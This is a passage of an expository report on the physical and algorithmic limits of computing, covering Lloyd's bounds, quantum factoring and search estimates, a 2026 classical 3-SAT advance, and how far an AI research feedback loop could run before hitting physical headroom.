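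Later work still uses the energy limit. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) treats it as an upper bound on computing speed and proves that a general-purpose quantum computer can reach it. This result and Jordan's can both be right, because the 2024 proof concerns machines that move to a new orthogonal state with each operation, and Jordan's machine doesn't. Reilly and Lloyd also count operations by the energy formula, without discussing Jordan's objection. So Lloyd's figure is a reliable limit for computers that move through distinct states, including all ordinary ones, but it isn't a proven limit on all computing.

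### Limits that apply sooner

Chip designers face much tighter constraints. Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reviewed limits in manufacturing, energy, space and algorithms. He judged the bounds of Lloyd and of Krauss and Starkman too loose to affect practical computers. The industry consensus at the time was that Moore's law would end in 10 to 20 years, for both technical and economic reasons. TSMC's roadmap, with about one doubling of logic density per decade, suggests this forecast was roughly right.

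Markov considers limits on communication more realistic. One of the few he calls reasonably tight, from 1988, limits how much parallel processors can speed up a calculation. In t steps, signals can reach only about t³ processors in three dimensions, and each can perform at most t operations, so together they can do at most about t⁴ operations. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/4) steps on any number of processors, or T^(1/3) if they lie on a flat chip. For 10²⁴ operations, the minimum is about a million steps in three dimensions and a hundred million on a flat chip.

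The time signals take to travel along wires already limits chips. At a clock rate of 5 gigahertz, light travels only six centimetres per cycle, and signals in a chip are too slow to cross the chip in one cycle. Markov reports that 50 to 80% of the gates in fast chips were repeaters, which only boost signals along the wires.

Some limits also turned out to depend on assumptions that engineers could avoid. A classical formula for the blurring of light implies that a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chip makers used such lasers for processes they called 45 to 22 nanometres, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Industry roadmaps once expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but speeds levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

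### From one kilogram to the universe

More matter would allow more computing. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* later applied the same limits to everything that could have computed since the Big Bang. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) gives the result as at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

Krauss and Starkman looked at the future instead. Their 600-year limit on Moore's law assumes that a civilisation sends self-replicating machines in all directions at almost the speed of light. They also assume that the machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes, and beam the energy home. The expansion of the universe weakens the beams, and radiation from matter beyond a certain distance never arrives. The civilisation can collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in all, the energy in 4 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms of matter.

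They then divided this energy by Landauer's bound at the lowest temperature an accelerating universe allows, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, to get a total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. This total therefore limits how many bits a civilisation can erase, and reversible steps might not count towards it. If the machines computed where they are and sent back only the results, the total would be about a sixth as large. This smaller figure uses the energy limit on speed, so Jordan's objection applies to it.

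Krauss and Starkman also assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If it grew stronger, the limit would be lower. Their limit would be about 800 years if each doubling took two years instead of 18 months, and about 4,000 years if each took ten.

Lloyd's figure for one kilogram leads to a similar date. Going from one kilogram to 4 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms takes 168 doublings, or 336 years at Moore's pace. Adding the 214 years needed to reach the limit for one kilogram gives 550 years. But the extra matter is spread over billions of light-years, so no civilisation could collect it that quickly.

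### Why growth in resources must become polynomial

For a civilisation that expands at the speed of light, dividing the rate at which its reachable volume grows by the volume itself gives

(4πc³t²) / (4πc³t³/3) = 3/t

where t is the time since the expansion began. The volume doubles whenever t increases by 26%.

| Years since expansion began | Growth rate per year | Years until the volume doubles |
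|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 150 | 2% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 |

The pace of Moore's law is about 35% a year by the same measure. The volume's growth rate falls below that in less than nine years, and after 150 years it is below 2% a year, slower than world population grew at its fastest.

This limit would not constrain a civilisation at first, because it would be using very little of the matter within reach. Suppose it begins with a million tonnes of computing hardware, doubles it every two years and immediately starts expanding at the speed of light. After about 140 years, it would need as much matter as the Sun contains. Space near the Sun holds very roughly one solar mass per 350 cubic light-years, so the civilisation would run out of matter within reach after about 170 years. The growth of its hardware would then drop from 35% a year to less than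 2%. Its total computing could grow faster than its hardware only if it got more computing out of each kilogram, and the limits on a single kilogram would eventually stop that too.

In Krauss and Starkman's formula, the energy collected grows at first with the cube of the distance travelled, then more slowly. It stops growing at about seven billion light-years, because energy from farther away could never get back.

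A stricter limit applies to information. Jordan notes that the most information any region can hold is thought to be proportional to its surface area, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. For a sphere expanding at light speed, this maximum grows as t², so its growth rate, 2/t, falls below 2% a year after 100 years instead of 150. Matter would run out long before this limit was reached. After 150 years, the area limit would be about 10¹⁰⁶ bits, while all the matter within reach could store about 10⁶⁶ bits at the density of Lloyd's fireball. Even the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that Krauss and Starkman calculated are less than a hundredth of the area limit for the largest region their civilisation could ever observe.

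## What quantum computers speed up: factoring and search

Lloyd's limits cap the number of operations a kilogram of matter can perform in a second. How long a problem takes also depends on how many operations it needs, and for some problems a quantum computer needs far fewer than any known method on an ordinary, or classical, computer. The reduction is enormous for factoring large numbers. It is smaller for searching a list of possibilities, a much more common task, where a quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the number of steps a classical computer needs.

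### Qubits and interference

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has an amplitude for each value, and squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of measuring that value. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One common gate turns a 0 into a superposition in which 0 and 1 both have amplitude 1/√2, and a 1 into the same superposition with a minus sign on the 1. After one use of the gate on a 0, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

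After two uses, with no measurement in between, two routes lead to a 1, and their amplitudes, 1/2 and −1/2, cancel. The amplitudes of the two routes to a 0 are both 1/2 and add up to 1, so the result is certain to be 0. By contrast, tossing a coin a second time never undoes the randomness of the first toss. Physicists call this adding and cancelling of amplitudes interference, and quantum speed-ups depend on it.

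Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once comes from this growth in amplitudes. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*, for instance, explains that the machines run calculations in parallel, so that adding qubits boosts their performance exponentially.

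A quantum computer can put n qubits into a superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs and apply a function to all of them at once, but a measurement then gives only one random input with its output, and the rest is lost. A laptop could do the same by picking an input at random and computing the function for it. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can read more than n bits out of n qubits, however many amplitudes describe them. A useful algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems.

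### Factoring by finding a period

Multiplying 593 by 829 is easy, but recovering the two factors from their product, 491,597, is much harder (example from MIT Technology Review's *How a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA encryption in 8 hours*). RSA encryption relies on this difference. A typical key contains a 2048-bit number, about 617 digits long, that is the product of two secret primes.

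In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring such numbers. It starts by turning the problem into a search for a period. To factor N, pick a random number g and take the remainders when N divides g, g², g³ and so on. The remainders eventually reach 1 and then repeat. If this first happens at an even power r, then N divides

g^r − 1 = (g^(r/2) − 1) × (g^(r/2) + 1)

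Unless N divides one of the brackets on its own, each bracket shares a factor with N.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the case N = 77 with g = 18. The remainders of the powers of 18 start 18, 16, 57 and first reach 1 at the 30th power, so the period is 30. Since 18¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 43, 18¹⁵ − 1 and 18¹⁵ + 1 leave 42 and 44. 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44 shares the factor 11. With g = 15 the period is 5, which is odd, so one has to pick another g, but at least half of all choices work.

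Finding the period is the only step that needs a quantum computer. For N = 77, thirteen qubits can hold every exponent from 0 to 8,191 in superposition. The machine computes the remainder for all of them and then measures the remainder. This leaves only the exponents that give the measured remainder, which are spaced 30 apart. Measuring the exponent now would not reveal that spacing, because it would give one random member of a series with a random starting point.

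Instead, the machine applies the quantum Fourier transform. This gives each possible outcome c an amplitude that is a sum of arrows, one for every remaining exponent. Each arrow is turned by 30c/8192 of a full circle from the one before. If 30c/8192 is nearly a whole number, the arrows line up and add. Otherwise they point in all directions and cancel.

The outcome is therefore very likely to be close to a multiple of 8192/30. For example, 1,911 is close to seven times 8192/30, so 1911/8192 is almost exactly 7/30, and a short classical calculation recovers the 30. Sometimes the multiplier shares a factor with 30, which hides the true period, and the machine has to run again.

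The number of gates in Shor's original method grows with the cube of the number of digits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) describes a version that needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates (reversible gates that can compute AND) for a 2048-bit key. The US standards institute NIST estimates that breaking such a key on a classical computer takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, operations. The quantum method therefore takes about 10²⁴ times fewer steps, a reduction equal to 79 doublings.

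Gidney's machine would be very slow per step, completing about 15,000 Toffoli gates per second, while NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second. The quantum machine would still finish in five days, whereas Rubin would need almost five billion years even if each classical step took only one operation. This comparison uses the best known classical methods, and nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible.

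### Logical and physical qubits

Current qubits have errors roughly once in a thousand operations, and factoring a large key takes billions of operations, so the machine must correct errors as it runs. It cannot keep spare copies of its qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Measuring a qubit to check it would also destroy the superposition.

The simplest code avoids this problem by storing 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and measuring only whether neighbouring qubits match. If the first two differ and the last two match, the first has flipped, and the machine can flip it back without measuring the stored value. The code fails when two of the three qubits flip. If each flips with probability p, the chance of this is about 3p², or three in a million when p is one in a thousand.

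Qubits also undergo phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude. This code cannot detect them. The surface code handles both kinds of error on a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. A patch of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors at once and uses 2(d + 1)² physical qubits to store one logical, or error-corrected, qubit. Gidney chose a distance of 25, which requires 1,352 physical qubits for each logical one and gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit in each round of correction. One run takes about 7 × 10¹³ rounds, summed over all logical qubits, so it has a 93% chance of finishing without a logical error.

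Google's Willow chip showed how far real hardware was from this in December 2024. It stored one logical qubit in 101 physical ones, at distance 7, with an error rate of 0.143% per round. Each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. If that factor held for larger patches, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per round would take a distance of 81 and about 13,400 physical qubits per logical one, ten times Gidney's number. Better physical qubits would lower this overhead quickly, because the improvement compounds with each increase in distance.

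### From 20 million qubits to 22,593

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025, under the same hardware assumptions, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than one million qubits but raised the time to about five days.

Part of the reduction came from needing fewer logical qubits. Researchers had assumed that calculating with an n-bit number required at least n logical qubits, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites a design with about 6,190 for a 2048-bit key. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately, using remainders from division by many small primes, so that no intermediate result needs n qubits. Their method needed about n/2 logical qubits but two trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney cut the gate count more than a hundredfold and used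 1,409 logical qubits.

At any moment, most of these logical qubits are idle, so Gidney stores 1,280 of them in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each. The other 131 stay in ordinary patches of 1,352 physical qubits each. Another 170,000 physical qubits provide working space and prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. The total is 897,864 physical qubits.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of physical qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) brought the estimate below 100,000 in *The Pinnacle Architecture*. They assumed the same physical error rate and speeds, but used quantum low-density parity-check codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. The checks in these codes involve qubits that are not neighbours, so the hardware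 needs longer connections.

Other designs use neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and can move around. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the lowest qubit count so far, and Live Science reports that a machine with 26,000 such qubits could factor a 2048-bit key in about seven months. In *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, Xue and Covey (2026) described a larger design that spreads half a million atoms over linked modules. They found that the links would make the calculation only 16% slower than on a single module.

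Pappalardo and colleagues work mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, which builds superconducting circuits called cat qubits. Adding photons to a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. The error-correcting code can then mainly correct phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. In October 2026 they estimated that the computation would take 3.14 days and 22,593 cat qubits for 1,433 logical qubits, or about 16 physical qubits for each logical one.

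Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time gives a fairer comparison.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Days | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting grid, 2019 | 20 million | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| Superconducting grid, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Neutral atoms, March 2026 | 26,000 | about 210 | 5.5 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 | 0.07 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed fell by more than 95%, but the product of qubits and running time fell by only a third. Most of that progress came from accepting a longer calculation on a smaller machine, which is useful while qubits are scarce but doesn't reduce that product. Only the cat-qubit estimate is much lower on both measures, and it depends on qubits that nobody has built.

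From 2019 to October 2026, the estimated number of qubits needed halved about every nine months. This trend should not be extrapolated far, because at 16 physical qubits per logical qubit, four more halvings would leave only one, with no protection against errors. Further reductions would then need an algorithm that uses fewer logical qubits.

### The machines of 2026

No working machine comes close to these designs. Live Science's report on the atomic estimate put the best processors at hundreds of qubits. The largest array of atoms, at the California Institute of Technology, holds 6,100 qubits but is not a working computer, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*.

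The cat-qubit estimate assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. UA.News reports that Alice & Bob has reached 44 minutes with 11 photons. That is about a million times too short. If the qubits went an hour between bit flips, an extra layer of error correction would make up the difference but raise the total to about 45,000 qubits. Adding photons should lengthen the time between bit flips exponentially, but it also causes more phase flips.

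Records for factoring small numbers are a poor guide to progress, because simple shortcuts work on such numbers. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a different code-breaking problem as an intermediate test. Classical computers can already solve it, but solving it on a quantum computer would use every component needed to break a 2048-bit key, and would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers it settled, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, that quantum computers can outperform classical ones on some tasks. But in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026), he wrote that large-scale error correction was still in the future and that practical usefulness remained an open question.

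### Grover's search and why nothing beats it

Suppose one item in a list of N is the right one, and the only way to recognise it is to check it. A classical computer needs N/2 checks on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that needs about (π/4)√N.

The machine starts with an amplitude of 1/√N on every item. Each step flips the sign of the right item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. With four items, every amplitude starts at 1/2. After the flip, the right item's amplitude is −1/2 and the average is 1/4. The reflection changes the right item's amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so a single check is enough.

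In a longer list of N items, each step adds about 2/√N to the right item's amplitude. After t steps the amplitude is about 2t/√N, and the chance of finding the item is the square of that, about 4t²/N. Classical guessing gives t/N. The gain comes entirely from this squaring, which is why Grover's method is much weaker than Shor's, in which nearly all the wrong answers cancel at once.

Charles Bennett, whose method lets computers run without erasing bits, proved with three colleagues that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better. They considered an algorithm that makes T checks on a list with no right item. Each check acts on a superposition of items whose squared amplitudes add up to at most 1, so the total over all T checks is at most T. At least one of the N items must therefore receive a total of no more than T/N.

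Now make that neglected item the right one. At each check, the machine's state changes by at most twice the item's amplitude. The amplitudes have the largest possible sum when they are all equal, at 1/√N, so the total change is at most

2 × T × (1/√N) = 2T/√N

If T is much smaller than √N, the final state is almost the same as it would be if no item were right, so no measurement can reliably tell the two cases apart. The proof covers only searches where the only way to get information is to check items. Problems with more structure, such as factoring, can allow larger speedups.

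### How long a search must run to pay off

If a quantum computer takes τ seconds per step and a classical one makes R checks per second, a search through N items takes about τ√N seconds on the first and N/R on the second. The times are equal when √N = τR, so the quantum machine wins only on runs longer than

τ²R seconds

If a quantum computer takes a millisecond per step and a classical computer makes 10¹³ checks per second, both need 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to search 10²⁰ items. On a larger search that took the quantum computer ten times as long, it would be only ten times faster than the classical one.

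These speeds are fair to the quantum computer. At 10¹³ checks per second, a Rubin chip can do 3,500 four-bit operations per check. In Gidney's design, adding two 33-bit numbers takes up to two milliseconds, so a millisecond isn't enough for even one such addition. If a check required a hundred of these additions in a row, each step would take 0.2 seconds and the break-even time would be about 13,000 years. Designs with more qubits could run faster, but the classical computer can also use more chips. Dividing the list among a thousand of them multiplies the break-even time by a thousand.

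A slightly larger gain changes the picture completely. The table keeps the same two speeds and varies only the number of quantum steps.

| Quantum steps for N classical checks | Break-even run |
|---|---|
| N^(1/2) | 4 months |
| N^(1/3) | 100 seconds |
| N^(1/4) | 2 seconds |

Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google concluded in *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (2021) that square-root gains would not help on early error-corrected machines, even if logical gates were more than ten times faster, and that fourth-root gains looked far more practical. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer agreed about square-root gains in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), where they compared a future quantum computer, under optimistic assumptions, with a single GPU.

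The physicist Xavier Waintal has gone further and argued that Grover's algorithm offers no speed-up even in theory. One argument, which Aaronson quotes, concerns noise. A search over n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so if each step fails with probability p, the chance of a run without errors is roughly

e^(−p × 2^(n/2))

This is an exponential of an exponential, so it falls extremely fast. The objection is decisive for machines without error correction. With error correction, p falls exponentially as the code distance grows, so the distance only has to rise in proportion to n. In the surface code, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit then grows as n², which is a large overhead but doesn't cancel the square-root speedup.

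Waintal also described a classical algorithm that performs Grover's task efficiently when the checking circuit is easy to simulate, and demonstrated it on 3-SAT logic puzzles. In *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, Aaronson replied that nobody expected Grover's method to give a square-root gain over the best classical algorithms for 3-SAT, which exploit the puzzle's structure. A better test is Circuit SAT, which asks whether any input makes a given logic circuit output 1. Aaronson wrote that researchers strongly believed this problem takes about 2ⁿ steps classically for n inputs, compared with about 2^(n/2) using Grover's method.

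Quantum computers may offer larger gains on some optimisation problems. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Speedup Found for Huge Class of Hard Problems* (2025) describes an algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry, which finds good solutions faster than any known classical method. Ronald de Wolf, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, was enthusiastic but thought a classical algorithm might still catch up. Classical algorithms have caught up with most earlier quantum speed-ups.

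### A classical surprise for 3-SAT

In October 2026 classical computing made progress on 3-SAT, one of the most studied hard problems. In a 3-SAT puzzle, a player sets n switches. Every rule names up to three of them and gives a required position for each, and the player obeys the rule by getting at least one of those positions right. The problem is to find out whether some setting satisfies every rule at once. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and Grover's method reduces this to about 2^(n/2), or 1.41ⁿ. Even before the October advance, the best classical algorithms took fewer steps than that, about 1.31ⁿ.

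The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the exponent must always be at least some fixed fraction of n. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O(...) hides a constant factor. Divided by n, the exponent slowly falls to zero, so for large enough puzzles it drops below n/2 or any other fixed fraction of n. This also disposes of a conjecture about quantum computers. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states it in the form that Aaronson and colleagues gave it in 2020: with long enough rules, no quantum algorithm could do much better than 2^(n/2). The new algorithms work for any fixed length of rule, and a quantum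 computer could run them too.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a tiny puzzle. It has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on", and five of the eight settings obey both. The rules share switch 2, so one cannot count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The trick is to replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend:

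(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

The count then becomes 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second rule no longer involves switch 2, so the puzzle splits and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Working back from that value with the slope of −2 gives 5 at T = 0, which is the number of settings that obey the original rules. Larger puzzles give a curve instead of a straight line. The algorithm calculates points on the curve at values of T where the puzzle nearly splits into small parts, and uses them to reconstruct the value at T = 0.

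The new algorithms are useless in practice. OpenAI gave no value for the hidden constant. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the algorithm would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. By the same formula, beating Grover's 2^(n/2) would take about 10⁹¹⁶ switches. Using the constants in OpenAI's proof, Dias and Lima found no guaranteed gain for any puzzle that anyone could write down, provided the number of rules per switch is limited.

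*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improved Anthropic's version for puzzles with as many rules as switches. The improved version would overtake the best earlier algorithms at about 2⁴²⁰ rules. This is about 10¹²⁶, more than the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that Krauss and Starkman thought a civilisation could ever process. The paper also proved that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid could give an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so better constants alone will not make the method usable.

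Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that the result was still theoretical but opened the possibility of much more efficient computing. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone. Both views seem fair, since a new method might work at realistic sizes but would need a further idea.

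Most of the theory built on the hypothesis also still holds in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues return to a conjecture from 1990, which implies that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent grows faster than n^c for any such c.

The new algorithms also leave the best case for Grover's method intact, at least for large circuits. Turning a circuit into a 3-SAT puzzle adds a switch for every gate, so a circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes a puzzle with more than n² switches. On such a puzzle, the new algorithms' guaranteed running time is worse than that of trying all 2ⁿ inputs. For circuits with only a few gates per input, they beat even Grover's method once n is large enough.

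### What happens to the physical limits

Quantum algorithms don't change the physical limits on computing with a kilogram of matter. Lloyd's maximum speed and the Bekenstein bound on memory come from quantum mechanics, so they apply to quantum computers too. A better algorithm lets a machine solve a larger problem with the same number of operations. For factoring, the saving of 79 doublings equals about 160 years of Moore's law, but it happens only once and doesn't help with most other calculations.

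When a classical computer becomes twice as fast, it can search a list twice as long in the same time, which adds one bit to the search. With Grover's method, a quantum computer that becomes twice as fast can search a list four times as long, which adds two bits. If both kinds of hardware improved exponentially at the same rate, the largest possible search would grow by a steady number of bits per year, twice as many for the quantum machine. This growth would not accelerate, and it would stop when the hardware stopped improving.

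Landauer's bound also applies to quantum computers. Quantum gates are reversible and need not erase anything, but error correction constantly measures and resets qubits. About half the physical qubits in a surface code are there for these measurements, so Gidney's machine would produce some 4.5 × 10¹¹ check bits per second. Erasing them all uncompressed at room temperature would release at least 1.3 billionths of a watt, or about half a millijoule over five days. The true minimum is lower because most checks find no error, which makes the results easy to compress. In practice, the refrigerators and control electronics would use vastly more energy.

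### Energy savings and AI training

Whether a quantum computer saves energy depends on how many steps it saves. Suppose a quantum factoring machine draws a megawatt for five days, using about 4 × 10¹¹ joules. A classical attack with 2¹¹² operations, at a Rubin chip's energy per operation, would use about 3.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly three years of the world's electricity. The quantum machine would use almost a billion times less, so it would still save energy even if the assumed megawatt were far too low.

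In a search, the gain is small enough for the machine's power to matter a great deal. If the quantum computer draws P times as much power as the classical one, it saves energy only on runs longer than

P × τ²R seconds

A Rubin chip draws 2.3 kilowatts, so P is about 430 for a one-megawatt machine. At the speeds used earlier, the search would have to run for about 140 years before the quantum computer used less energy. Replacing ordinary data centres with quantum computers would therefore save electricity only if most of the work could be sped up by much more than search can, and nobody knows how to do that for most of it.

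AI training looks particularly unsuitable for quantum computers, because it turns a huge amount of data into a huge number of parameters. In Gidney's design, looking up a value in a table of 64 entries takes up to two milliseconds, and the time grows in proportion to the table's length. At that rate, one pass through ten trillion pieces of text would take about ten years.

Getting the trained model out would be no easier. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Holevo's theorem, a machine with 1,409 logical qubits can output at most 1,409 bits per run, so it would need at least 11 billion runs, which would take 360 years at one second each. A quantum computer might still speed up a smaller calculation within training, but only if that calculation had a short input, a short output and a speedup well beyond a square root.

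Hoefler and colleagues made a similar point about data in general, and expected quantum computers to be useful mainly for long calculations on small inputs. They considered chemistry and materials science the most promising fields, because a problem about a molecule can take a classical computer an enormous number of steps even when the molecule's description is short.

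## How far an AI feedback loop could run before physics stops it

A better algorithm, such as Shor's method for factoring, can speed up a computation as much as many generations of better chips. The argument for a technological singularity is that AI systems will take over the search for better AI algorithms, so that each improvement helps find the next. Kremer's model of population has the same kind of loop between people and ideas.

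### When a feedback loop speeds up

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Let S be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful AI work one chip can do, and let E be all the research effort so far. A common assumption is that

S = cE^r

where c is a constant. Each doubling of total research effort then brings r doublings of efficiency.

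To double E, the AI researchers have to do as much work as everyone before them put together. Doing so raises efficiency by a factor of 2^r, so the same chips do 2^r times as much research per month. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Each round therefore takes half as long as the one before if r is 2, and 41% longer if r is 0.5.

In the growth equation used throughout, this corresponds to

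k = 1 − 1/r

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is 1, and polynomial, with a gradually falling growth rate, if r is below 1.

For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5. The time needed for n doublings is

60 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months

so the formula reaches infinity at 60 months. With a headroom of 200, growth stops after about 49 months, and with a headroom of a million it stops after about 59. Five thousand times more room lets growth continue for only ten more months. The table gives the years until growth reaches the limit for other values of r.

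| Each doubling takes | r | Headroom 200 | Headroom 1 million | Headroom 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 times as long | 1.2 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Equally long | 1.0 | 7.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 times as long | 0.9 | 11 | 57 | 440 |

When r is well above 1, the limit affects how far growth goes much more than when it ends. When r is below 1, growth becomes very slow long before it reaches a distant limit, so that limit hardly matters.

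The top row can't be right all the way to 10¹², because the last doubling would take about an hour and a half, while training a large model takes weeks or months. If no doubling can take less than a month, efficiency reaches a million after about 64 months and 10¹² after about 84, so the headroom affects the timing again.

A constant r is also impossible near a ceiling. At the ceiling, more research brings no improvement, so r is zero. If r starts above 1, it has to pass through 1 on the way to zero, and growth would start to slow at that point, some distance below the ceiling.

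### Estimates of r and the need for experiments

Nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The data on research effort and the resulting progress are also very poor.

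Estimates of r depend heavily on how software progress is measured. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every nine months, whereas OpenAI, which tracked the computing needed to reach one fixed score, found a doubling every 16 months. Since r is proportional to the pace of improvement, using OpenAI's figure instead of Epoch AI's would cut an estimated r of 3 to about 1.7. The slower figure is probably the better guide to a loop with a fixed number of chips, because some past improvements worked only on larger hardware.

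The main objection to a fast loop is that AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour can be human or AI, and computing means the chips available for research. With the chips fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed the same figure for doubling the speed of overall research.

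This raises the value r must exceed for acceleration from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, because only 0.55 of each doubling in labour counts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for the labour exponent and 0.95 for r. Their product is 0.64, which is below 1, so a loop with those values would fade.

The formula may overestimate the feedback loop, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If every idea needed a test of a certain size, research would have a maximum speed however many AI researchers took part. But the formula may also underestimate the loop, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, unless researchers have to test each idea on models as large as the latest ones.

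*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to combine these factors to forecast what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. It gives a chance of about 60% that better software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. A reader of the version on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The percentages are best read as considered opinions.

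### Forethought's three kinds of headroom

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far an AI feedback loop could go if no human decision or institution slowed it. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. AI could increase effective compute by writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots.

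| Source of growth | Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 40 |
| Better chips of the present kind | 2 | 7 |
| Better chips, up to near Landauer's bound | 6 | 20 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 14 | 47 |

Software and chip design together give 18 orders of magnitude. Building more chips raises the total to 23 with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the energy the Sun gives off.

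For current chips, Forethought uses the 200-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS. For technology beyond CMOS, it starts from Landauer's bound, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one must erase at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above its figure of 10¹³ for chips in 2025.

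Ordinary circuits could not get that close. An 8-bit multiplier needs more than 64 gates and erases roughly a hundred bits, and reliable switching uses about 90 times the energy of Landauer's bound for each bit. Together these lower the estimate by about three orders of magnitude. Regaining them would require at least partly reversible circuits, which could in principle go beyond 6.5.

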